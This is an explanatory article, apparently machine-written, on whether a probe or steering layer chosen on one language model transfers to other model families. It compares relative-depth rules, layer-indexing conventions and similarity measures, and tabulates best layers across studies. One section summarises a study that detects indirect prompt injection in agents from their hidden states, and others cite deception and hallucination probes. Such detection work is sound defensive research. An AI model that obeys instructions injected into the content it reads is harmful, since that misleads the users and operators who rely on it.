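# Does a probe layer chosen on one language model transfer to other model families?

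## What is an anchor layer, and why does a study need one?

An anchor layer is a layer of a neural network that researchers choose on one model, or by a rule they set beforehand, and then use on other models as well. The term comes from interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Interpretability studies often examine a single layer of a language model, so a study that covers several model families, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, needs a way to choose the layer in each. Some researchers search carefully on one model and use the layer they find there on the rest. Whether that layer suits the other families depends on how similar they are internally.

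### From a sentence to a probe score

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. The residual stream is the running sum at each token, made up of the token's initial embedding and all the updates so far. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual-stream vector, so a researcher can examine the same token's vector after any of 32 layers.

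Suppose the question is whether the model registers that a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" through several models, along with false ones, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They used the last token because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the whole statement is available only at the end. At each layer they then fitted a linear probe: a set of weights $w$, one for each number in the vector, that turns a recorded vector $h$ into a probability,

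$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector over the training sentences and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights are themselves a vector. It points along the direction that separates the true sentences from the false ones, and Poulis and colleagues call it the truth direction at that layer.

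Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly drawn true statement above a randomly drawn false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 1 means the two groups are "perfectly linearly separable at that layer" (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026). A score far below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These probes were already near-perfect on statements of the same kind, but they scored close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes trained the same way around the middle of the network handled both kinds. The early probes had apparently picked up something about the wording of a sentence, and their scores on plain statements did not show this.

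A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that this difference of class means generalised to new datasets as well as fitted probes did. The two directions can still differ a good deal, because a fitted probe tilts away from the difference of means whenever doing so separates the training examples better. Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the model. A direction becomes a steering vector when a multiple of it is added to the residual stream while the model runs, and interventions of this kind made LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. A probe score shows only that the information is present, whereas steering tests whether the model's later computations respond to it.

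Each of these measurements is made at one layer. A layer sweep repeats a measurement at every layer, or at an even sample of layers, and produces a curve called the depth profile. Poulis and colleagues found that the profile for the city statements reaches its maximum in the early to middle layers, while the score for arithmetic statements such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" rises much later. They concluded that no single layer is best for every task, even within one model.

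### Why studies settle on one layer anyway

Studies use an anchor layer partly to save computation, though this matters more for steering than for probing. A single pass through the model gives the residual stream at every layer, so a probing sweep adds only a small classifier per layer. A steering sweep needs new text for every layer and every setting. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) steered a 28-layer model towards three emotions at two strengths, with five random seeds and twenty prompts. Doing this at every layer took 16,800 generations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) swept ten depths in three models and had to cut the number of directions tried at each depth from fourteen to six to keep the computing time manageable.

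Some tools exist for only a few of a model's layers. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations into a large set of features, many with a recognisable meaning such as "culinary terms". Each autoencoder is trained on a particular layer, and training one takes a lot of compute. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, wanted to steer five models at similar depths. For the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, they used an autoencoder trained at layer 50 of 80. They took their steering directions from it but applied them at layer 33, where the results were better. Across the five models, the steered layers were between 41% and 62% of the way through the network.

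Comparing model families also requires a single score for each family, which a table of scores at every layer doesn't provide. Fixing the layer in advance provides that score and removes the temptation to report whichever layer scored highest. Accordingly, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) placed its ordinary baseline probe at a preset relative depth of 0.8 in every model.

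These reasons are about convenience and do not show that a concept is represented in only one layer. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that representations may span several layers. Sharkey and colleagues consider individual layers too coarse a unit for dividing a network into meaningful parts.

### Getting from one model's layer to another's

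Suppose a search on a 32-layer model selects layer 14, and the next model has 48 layers. One option is to use layer 14 again. This is harmless when the two models have the same number of layers, but here layer 14 is only 29% of the way through the network, which corresponds to a depth between layers 9 and 10 in the first model.

The usual alternative is to keep the relative depth. Layer 14 of 32 sits at 14/32 = 0.4375, and 0.4375 × 48 = 21, so the matching layer in a 48-layer model is 21. Sadeghi and Becker chose their layers this way in advance, using layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B and layer 21 in Gemma-3-12B-it, all at about 0.44 of the depth. Other rules of thumb also use relative depth, such as choosing the layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude, Anthropic's model. This assumes that a deeper network goes through the same stages as a shallower one, with each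 stage proportionally longer, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses relative depth to compare models that take images as well as text, but warns that two layers at the same relative depth need not perform identical computations.

The remaining option is to choose a layer separately for each model, by repeating the sweep on data set aside for the purpose and taking the best layer. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) did this for 14 models, steering them towards the use of analogies and scoring every layer on 100 development prompts. The best layer was 11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 in Gemma-2-27B-IT and 24 in Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. This design has no anchor layer, but it still applies the same criterion for "best" to every model, and criteria differ between studies. Marks and Tegmark located their layer by patching, which means copying activations from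 a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checking whether the model's verdict changes. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, took the layer at which the vectors for 21 emotions point in the most different directions. Wang and colleagues scored each layer once for reading and once for steering, and the best layer was different for each.

A study can also mix approaches by choosing a layer separately for each model and then keeping it fixed across datasets. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) swept all layers on a validation split, found that the best one hardly changed from dataset to dataset, and then used layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

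### Two papers' "0.45" may not be the same layer

Relative depth sounds unambiguous, but researchers compute it in more than one way. With $L$ layers numbered from 0, Sadeghi and Becker, Jeong, and McKenzie and colleagues all divide the index by $L$. Wang and colleagues and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* divide by $L-1$, so that the last layer comes out at exactly 1. An author who numbers layers from 1 gets a third value. For the example above:

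| Convention | Layer with index 14 in a 32-layer model | Match in a 48-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Index from 0, divided by $L$ | 14/32 = 0.438 | index 21 |
| Index from 0, divided by $L-1$ | 14/31 = 0.452 | index 21.2, rounded to 21 |
| Position from 1, divided by $L$ | 15/32 = 0.469 | position 22.5, so index 21 or 22 |

The two conventions, dividing layer $\ell$ by $L-1$ or by $L$, differ by $\ell / (L(L-1))$. This gap grows with depth and reaches $1/L$, one layer's width, at the top. Wang and colleagues report the best probing layer of their 28-layer model as 1.00, whereas dividing by $L$ would give 0.96. Rounding can introduce a difference of about the same size. They carried layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of that model to layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 of a 32-layer one, although layer 22 scales to about 25 under either formula. These differences don't matter where the depth profile is flat, but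 they can where it is steep or when someone tries to reproduce an exact number.

Software libraries can also shift the layer number by one. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's activations, numbers its blocks from 0. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after block 5. (Newer versions prefer `blocks.5.hook_out` and keep the old name as an alias, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*.) Hugging Face's Transformers library instead returns a list called `hidden_states`. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes it as one entry for the embeddings plus one for the output of each layer, so entry 0 holds the embeddings and entry $N+1$ holds the output of block $N$. Jeong checked this on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and found that emotion vectors from `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` and `hidden_states[12]`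 had a cosine similarity of 0.999998, which is equality up to rounding error. A researcher who reads "layer 14" in a TransformerLens paper and loads `hidden_states[14]` is therefore working one layer too low. The last layer needs a separate check, because some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it.

### What "it transfers" can mean

The weakest claim that a probe result transfers to another model is that the concept can be read somewhere in that model. To test this for the concept of truth, one trains a new probe on the other model's activations, at whatever layer works, and measures its AUROC. A high AUROC supports the claim but doesn't show whether the same depth works in both models.

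A stronger claim is that the concept peaks at the same depth. Jeong's results show that two models can organise a concept in much the same way but at different depths. Jeong measured the similarity between every pair of emotion vectors in Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct and in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and the two patterns of similarity correlated at 0.81. Both models have 28 layers, but the layer that best separated the emotions was 15 in Qwen and 11 in Llama. A truth probe's score might peak at other layers.

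A separate claim is that the same direction works in both models. This usually cannot be tested literally, because a probe's weights have to be translated before they can be used in another model. The models Bakker and Louizos studied have residual streams from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers wide, and even at equal width, two separately trained models need not use the same coordinates. Bakker and Louizos avoid this problem by describing each example by its angular distances to a fixed set of reference examples that every model processes, 300 of them in the question-answering tasks. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common falsehoods, probes that predicted the correct answer reached an average AUROC of 0.891 when trained and tested on the same model and 0.725 when transferred from another. On MMLU, a broader knowledge test, the average fell only from 0.962 to 0.959. Their method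 pools the activations of all layers, so a badly chosen layer cannot explain the drop on TruthfulQA. The target model's activations contained the information needed to predict the answer, but the transferred probes recovered only part of it.

An anchor layer is a place in the network, whereas the "anchors" in Bakker and Louizos, and in earlier work on comparing representations between networks, are inputs used as reference examples. The term is also unrelated to anchoring bias, the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces inside Llama and Qwen models.

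Reusing an anchor layer relies on only a weak version of the claim about depth. A probe on the target model has to score nearly as well at the anchor layer as at that model's best layer. The two models' best layers can be several layers apart if the target model's scores stay near their peak over a range of layers that includes the anchor.

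## Do layers at the same relative depth correspond across model families?

Researchers can test the assumption behind the relative-depth rule without choosing a concept to probe for. They run the same texts through two models and check which pairs of layers, one from each model, represent the texts most similarly. Because the two models' vectors can't be compared directly, researchers compare relations among the texts, such as which texts lie close together in each model.

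### A diagonal in the grid of layer pairs

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, made this comparison for 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their texts were 2,048 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news pages. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text after every layer. They then listed each text's ten nearest neighbours at that layer, meaning the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. The mutual nearest-neighbour score of two layers $f$ and $g$ is the average share of these lists on which the layers agree:

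$$m_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{t \in D} \big|\,N_k^f(t) \cap N_k^g(t)\,\big|,$$

where $D$ is the set of texts, $N_k^f(t)$ is the list for text $t$ at layer $f$, and $k$ is 10. Identical lists give a score of 1. Two unrelated layers would score about 10/2,047, or 0.005.

One of the texts announces a training series for ice climbers. Its neighbour lists at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of ten entries. Many of the shared texts end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, and both layers may be encoding that feature. The lists at layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share six entries, but the Llama lists at layers 10 and 30 have none in common. The neighbours change with depth in Llama, and they go through a similar sequence of changes in Gemma.

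To see whether this holds generally, Wolfram and Schein scored every layer of one model against every layer of another and arranged the scores in a grid, or affinity matrix. If proportional depths correspond, the high scores should run along the diagonal, from the two first layers to the two last. They found this pattern in every pair of models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the cells of a grid are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each grid into small blocks and reassembled them at random 100,000 times, which keeps the local resemblance but destroys the diagonal. The gap between scores on and off the diagonal was larger in the real grids than in almost all the scrambled ones. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005 with blocks of 5 × 5 cells and 0.015 with blocks of 10 × 10.

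The test defines "on the diagonal" loosely when two models differ in depth. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower one has $m$, layer $i$ of the deeper model counts as a match for layer $j$ of the shallower one whenever $j \le i \le j + n - m$. Gemma has 42 layers and Llama has 32, so each Llama layer has eleven possible matches. Llama's layer 10 can match any Gemma layer from 10 to 20, although the layer at the same proportional depth is 13. The test is therefore good evidence that the order of stages carries over, but much weaker evidence about which particular layers match. Wolfram and Schein also found the most similar layer in the other model for each layer. These best matches stayed fairly close to proportional depth in all the pairs, which is better support for the proportional rule.

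Layers at the same relative depth correspond less closely when the models differ greatly in size. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers match almost one to one, the middle layers of the larger model correspond to only a few layers of the smaller one, and the late layers all resemble one another. Wolfram and Schein suggest that a model of any size needs roughly the same early layers to parse its input, while the middle layers may do more optional work that a small model compresses. They estimate that the one-to-one match covers about the first 15 to 20 layers. If that is right, an early probe layer should keep its layer number in a much deeper model. Layer 10 of Mistral-7B would correspond to about layer 10 of Llama-3.1-70B, while scaling by depth would put it at layer 25.

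The match between layers also depends on the input text. Random strings of letters, digits and punctuation produced similar neighbours in different models but no diagonal, because early and late layers alike grouped the strings by their last few characters. Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two matched at every depth on web text, but their late layers diverged on prompts that test instruction-following. A late anchor layer chosen on a base model may therefore be less reliable in a chat model when the inputs are instructions. The sample contains no Qwen models, although studies of several families often include them.

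### Agreement at matched depths

Another way to compare layers is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures the distances between the representations of every pair of sentences in each model, then correlates the two models' rankings of those distances. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, applied it to 16 models, from older encoders such as BERT to Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Most of their results come from the next-to-last layer, but they repeated several analyses at matched relative depths.

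Under RSA, agreement between models fell with depth overall, but under two methods that fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's, it rose through the middle layers for some kinds of sentences. Wu and Khosla also tested which changes of meaning disturb the agreement, by measuring one model's distances between original sentences and altered ones. Replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" reduced agreement far more than changing word roles or sentence order did. The effect was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle of the network and shrank again towards the output. This fits the failure of Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes on negated statements. But the curves are averages over pairs of models, so we can't tell from them whether the effect peaks at the same depth in each family.

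Wu and Khosla also warn about relative depth 1, which they define as the last processing unit. This unit varies from model to model, and its output differs by a normalisation step from the next-to-last hidden state that they use elsewhere. Normalisation rescales a vector and can change distances between texts, so two studies of the same models may report different results for "the last layer".

A smaller study found weaker correspondence in the middle of the network. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared four transformers and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. All five models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the token vectors within each of 160 short sentences, then correlated the models' distances between sentences at five relative depths. The average correlation was at least 0.90 at the embeddings, which they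 attributed to shared words. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network and was about 0.65 at the final layer. Even the lowest values were well above chance, since shuffling the sentences gave correlations around zero.

Gabriel and colleagues conclude that aligning layer $k$ of one model with layer $k$ of another "is not meaningful". Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they measured agreement only at matching depths. A low score at 50% against 50% does not show that 50% against 60% would be better. They also found that two directions accounted for 98% to 99.8% of the variance in the sentence vectors in the middle layers of the four transformers, so distances there may depend mostly on those two directions. Wolfram and Schein found middle layers just as similar across models as early and late ones, but they looked only at nearest neighbours, at the last token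 and mostly in larger models.

### The same component in different layers

Two models could arrange texts similarly using components at different depths. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism and proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which a finding might carry over, only one of which is position, absolute or relative.

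Trott tried out the framework on 1-back heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that determines how much each token draws on the others, and a 1-back head draws mainly on the token immediately before. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is the average

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1).$$

Trott measured it on ten English stories in the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained and released with checkpoints saved during training. The sample included nine random seeds for each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Models of the same size share architecture and training data and differ only in random seed, so this is about as favourable a test of correspondence as possible.

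| Axis | What the models would share | Result for 1-back heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Heads with this attention pattern appeared at all four sizes; Trott did not test their effect on predictions |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the component forms | Very regular: around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The absolute or relative layer | Variable, with some tendency towards middle layers |
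| Relational | Connections to other components | Not tested |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights | Not tested |

The timing was so regular that a single curve over training steps explained 95% of the variance across all seeds and sizes, although larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The position of the heads varied even between seeds. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, a difference equivalent to about five layers of a 32-layer model.

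In a blog post on the same work, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), Trott notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary but its layer is not, so it would be reasonable to expect some regularity in depth. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token after it will come next, tend to be at similar relative depths in different models. The evidence on 1-back heads is also less firm for position than for timing, because only the results on position changed when Trott defined the heads differently.

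The consequences for a probe are milder than the table suggests, because a head writes its output into the residual stream, where later layers can still read it. If one model computes something in layer 3 and another in layer 4, a probe at layer 5 may find it in both. The earliest layer at which the probe can work still differs between the models, so an anchor near that point may not transfer.

### How much similarity arises by chance?

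Similarity scores also need a baseline, and the right baseline depends on the width and depth of the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined this problem for the hypothesis in their title, which holds that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow. Much of the evidence for it uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that takes all pairs of inputs into account. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' vectors for the same $n$ inputs, one row per input, after subtracting the averages. Then

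$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

In a finite sample, CKA gives even two unrelated models a score above zero. Each entry of $X^\top Y$, divided by $n-1$, is the covariance between one coordinate of the first model and one of the second. For unrelated coordinates with unit variance, this covariance is zero on average, but its square averages $1/(n-1)$. Models of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ have $d_x d_y$ such entries, so the squares add up to $d_x d_y/(n-1)$ on average. The denominator of CKA grows more slowly with width, so the score is roughly $d/n$ for two models of width $d$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. Wider models therefore get higher scores on the same inputs. Even when the models are related, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows with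 $n$ fixed, whatever their true similarity.

The nearest-neighbour score mostly avoids this problem. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on the width, and the researcher sets $k$. Gröger and colleagues also found that width causes almost no inflation in RSA.

Depth adds a second source of inflation, because many studies score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers have $M = L_A L_B$ pairs, and the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Suppose that each chance score has mean $\mu$ and exceeds it by $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread. The probability that at least one of the $M$ scores does so is then at most $M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. This bound is useful only once it drops below 1, at $t = \sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$. Integrating the probability over all $t$ gives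 a limit on the expected maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \;\le\; \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log M} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log M}} \;\le\; \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

with $C = 3$ for any $M$ of at least 2. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and the middle expression allows a chance maximum up to 3.5σ above the mean. For a 32-layer and a 42-layer model, with 1,344 pairs, it allows 4.1σ. The derivation doesn't require the pairs to be independent, but it gives only a ceiling. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the search has fewer effective comparisons than $M$ and the real inflation is usually smaller. (The best probe score in a layer sweep is a maximum too, and can be inflated in the same way.)

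To correct both effects, Gröger and colleagues put chance data through exactly the same search:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its vector for one sentence is paired with the other model's vector for a different sentence. Use the same shuffle at every layer, which preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers.
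3. Recompute the whole grid and take its maximum again.
4. Repeat $K$ times, with $K$ at least 200. The p-value is $(1 + b)/(K+1)$, where $b$ is the number of shuffled maxima that reach $T_{\text{obs}}$.

They also compute a calibrated score. At the 5% level with 200 shuffles, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st smallest of the 201 maxima, including the observed one. The calibrated score is $(T_{\text{obs}} - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or zero if $T_{\text{obs}}$ does not exceed $\tau$. With a threshold of 0.30, an observed maximum of 0.50 would become 0.29. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the maximum still selects pairs that scored high by chance. In simulations with unrelated random "models", the raw maximum of CKA rose with the number of layers, but the score calibrated on the maximum did not.

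Gröger and colleagues then reanalysed 204 pairings of a language model with an image model, using 1,024 images and their captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but barely changed the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score (0.85 to 0.84). Similarity in all 204 pairings was still above chance by both measures, but the growth of global similarity with scale largely disappeared. The remaining agreement was about which inputs are neighbours. For most pairings, similarity was not above chance by a version of CKA that is sensitive to the exact distances between close neighbours.

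These tests compared language models with image and video models, so they do not show how similar two language models are. For pairs of language models, Wu and Khosla found the reverse pattern at the next-to-last layer, with a correlation of about 0.53 over all distances but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs of sentences. They point out that the two studies address different questions, since Gröger and colleagues tested whether agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla tested at which scale a given pair of models agrees. The studies also use different measures, and two models can share the same ten neighbours but rank them differently by distance.

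The diagonal that Wolfram and Schein found is fairly safe from both kinds of inflation because they used nearest neighbours and compared averages over regions of the grid, without searching for a maximum. Shuffling the inputs would not be enough to establish a diagonal, since it only tests whether two models agree at all. The scrambled grids test whether they agree more at corresponding depths.

### From similar layers to a probe's best layer

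A probe's accuracy can depend on features that hardly affect a text's nearest neighbours. For example, one coordinate of a layer might be +0.1 for true statements and −0.1 for false ones, while hundreds of others vary with the topic by about 1. A statement's nearest neighbours would then be statements on the same topic, true or false, but a linear probe that uses only that one coordinate would still separate true from false perfectly. A second model could have nearly the same neighbours at the same depth but lack that coordinate, and its probe would do no better than chance.

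Two layers with quite different neighbours can also be equally good places for a probe. Neighbour lists change steadily with depth, but a concept can stay readable over many layers, as truth did for plain city statements in the model that Poulis and colleagues probed.

The direction between two groups of inputs is closer to what a probe uses. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared the vector from one concept to another, for example from "cat" to "dog", across 19 language models. After they rescaled the vectors and rotated one model's space onto the other's, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.36 for the concepts' positions. This is encouraging for difference-of-means probes, which are directions of this kind. But even if two models share a direction, it can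 separate the examples most cleanly at a different depth in each.

Similar geometry is therefore a reason to start looking at the same relative depth in a new model, especially when the models are similar in size and the inputs resemble ordinary text. But it doesn't show how far the peak for a particular concept will be from that depth. Jeong's two small models had closely related emotion geometry and the same number of layers, yet their peaks were four layers apart, a seventh of the network.

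## How far does the best layer move from one model to the next?

Repeating one layer sweep on several models shows where each model scores best, which is its peak. If peaks fell at similar relative depths, a layer chosen on one model would be a safe choice for the others. But in the widest recent comparison, peaks ranged from near the start of the network to its end.

### One probe in eight models

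In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They tested whether a model's activations show that it has just read an indirect prompt injection, whether or not it then obeys. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page.

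The researchers ran the models as agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. Each setting combined one of four task suites, one of six attacks and one of four system prompts. Of the 96 possible settings, 92 were usable. At each turn, the researchers recorded the residual stream after every layer, just before the model wrote its first token. They labelled the turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. They trained the probes on eight settings. The strictest test used 16 others, whose task suite, attack and system prompt were all absent from training. For GLM-5.2, this gave 25,271 training turns and 22,691 test turns.

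The probe with the highest AUROC on the strict test was at layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. In the other four models, it was in the last fifth of the network. The best probe in each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. Dong and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a layer for each model rather than use the same relative depth for all of them.

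They found these peaks on the strict test set itself and use them to describe where the signal is strongest. The AUROCs are therefore a little optimistic, and another test set could move a peak. For deployment, they recommend choosing the layer on a small separate set of labelled examples.

### Steering layers in four models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used validation data to choose a steering layer for each of seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts). For each behaviour, Raj built a steering vector at every layer from pairs of opposite answers and tested both adding and subtracting it. Raj then tried more strengths at the nine layers around the best one and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.

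In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which all have 32 layers, the chosen layers were between 11 and 16, or 0.35 to 0.52 of the depth. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, they were 17 to 19, or 0.63 to 0.70. Layer 13 was the choice in 15 of the 21 cases in the 32-layer models. The same relative depth in Qwen2.5 is layer 11, which is six to eight layers too early. Layer 13 itself would be four to six layers too early. The chosen settings worked as well on held-out data as on validation data (an average gain of 0.124 against 0.125), so Raj's layers are good, though neighbouring layers may be nearly as good.

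### The peaks side by side

Three other studies give a best probing layer for each model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes for hallucination on financial questions, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also tested probes for hallucination. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for deception in four sizes of Gemma 3. Depth in the table is the best layer divided by the model's number of layers, so Raj's depths are slightly lower than the published ones.

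| Measurement | Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection probe (Dong and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 2 | 0.06 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 18 | 0.28 |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 7 | 0.29 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 78 | 38 | 0.49 |
| | GPT-oss-20B | 24 | 20 | 0.83 |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 60 | 53 | 0.88 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 34 | 0.94 |
| | Kimi-K3 | 93 | 92 | 0.99 |
| Steering, range over seven behaviours (Raj) | Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.34–0.41 |
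| | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 |
| | Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.41–0.47 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Hallucination probe, financial questions (*Confidently Wrong*) | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | about 28 | about 0.67 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 36 | about 24 | about 0.67 |
| Hallucination probe, median over three datasets (*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*) | Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 |
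| | Qwen3 8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 64 | 53 | 0.83 |
| Deception probe (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*) | Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 8 | 0.31 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 27 | 0.44 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23 | 0.48 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 33 | 0.97 |

Three of the results are for Qwen3-8B. The two hallucination studies used different questions, but their probes peak within about a layer of each other. The injection probe peaks about ten layers later.

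### Different tasks in the same model

The best layer can vary as much with the task as with the model. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, the median best depth was 0.58 on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 0.69 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 0.83 on MedQA (medical questions). This range is wider than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the same study.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, steered three of Raj's four models on four behaviours. Their steering vectors kept only the directions to which the model's output is least sensitive. They rated each layer by its anti-steer rate, the share of inputs on which steering pushes the model's answer in the wrong direction. They tested only three layers for each model and behaviour, whereas Raj searched all layers. The three layers are shown here in brackets after the best one.

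| Behaviour | Study | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Azizi and colleagues | 21 (7, 14, 21) | 16 (8, 16, 24) | 15 (8, 15, 21) |
| Toxicity | Azizi and colleagues | 10 (10, 16, 22) | 20 (10, 12, 20) | 21 (8, 15, 21) |
| Sycophancy | Azizi and colleagues | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 19 (19, 20, 21) |
| Sycophancy | Raj | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Refusal | Azizi and colleagues | 20 (10, 16, 20) | 10 (10, 16, 20) | 8 (8, 10, 12) |
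| Refusal | Raj | 18 | 13 | 13 |

In both studies, the best layer for refusal is later in Qwen2.5 than in the other two models. The results differ for sycophancy, where Mistral has the latest layer in one study and the earliest in the other. Part of this difference arises because Azizi and colleagues tried only layers 19 to 21 for sycophancy in Mistral, so they could not have found Raj's layer 13. In eight of their twelve cases, the best layer was the earliest or latest one they tried, so the true peak may lie outside the range. The best layer tried can also work poorly. For refusal in Qwen2.5, steering at the best of the three layers still went the wrong way on 71% of inputs.

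The order in which concepts peak seems to carry over better than the depths themselves. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant a word is. Five of the models were encoders like BERT, which process a text in both directions, and five were decoders, the type that generates text from left to right. Instead of relying on the single best layer, Tikhomirova and Wulff computed a centre of mass for each depth profile:

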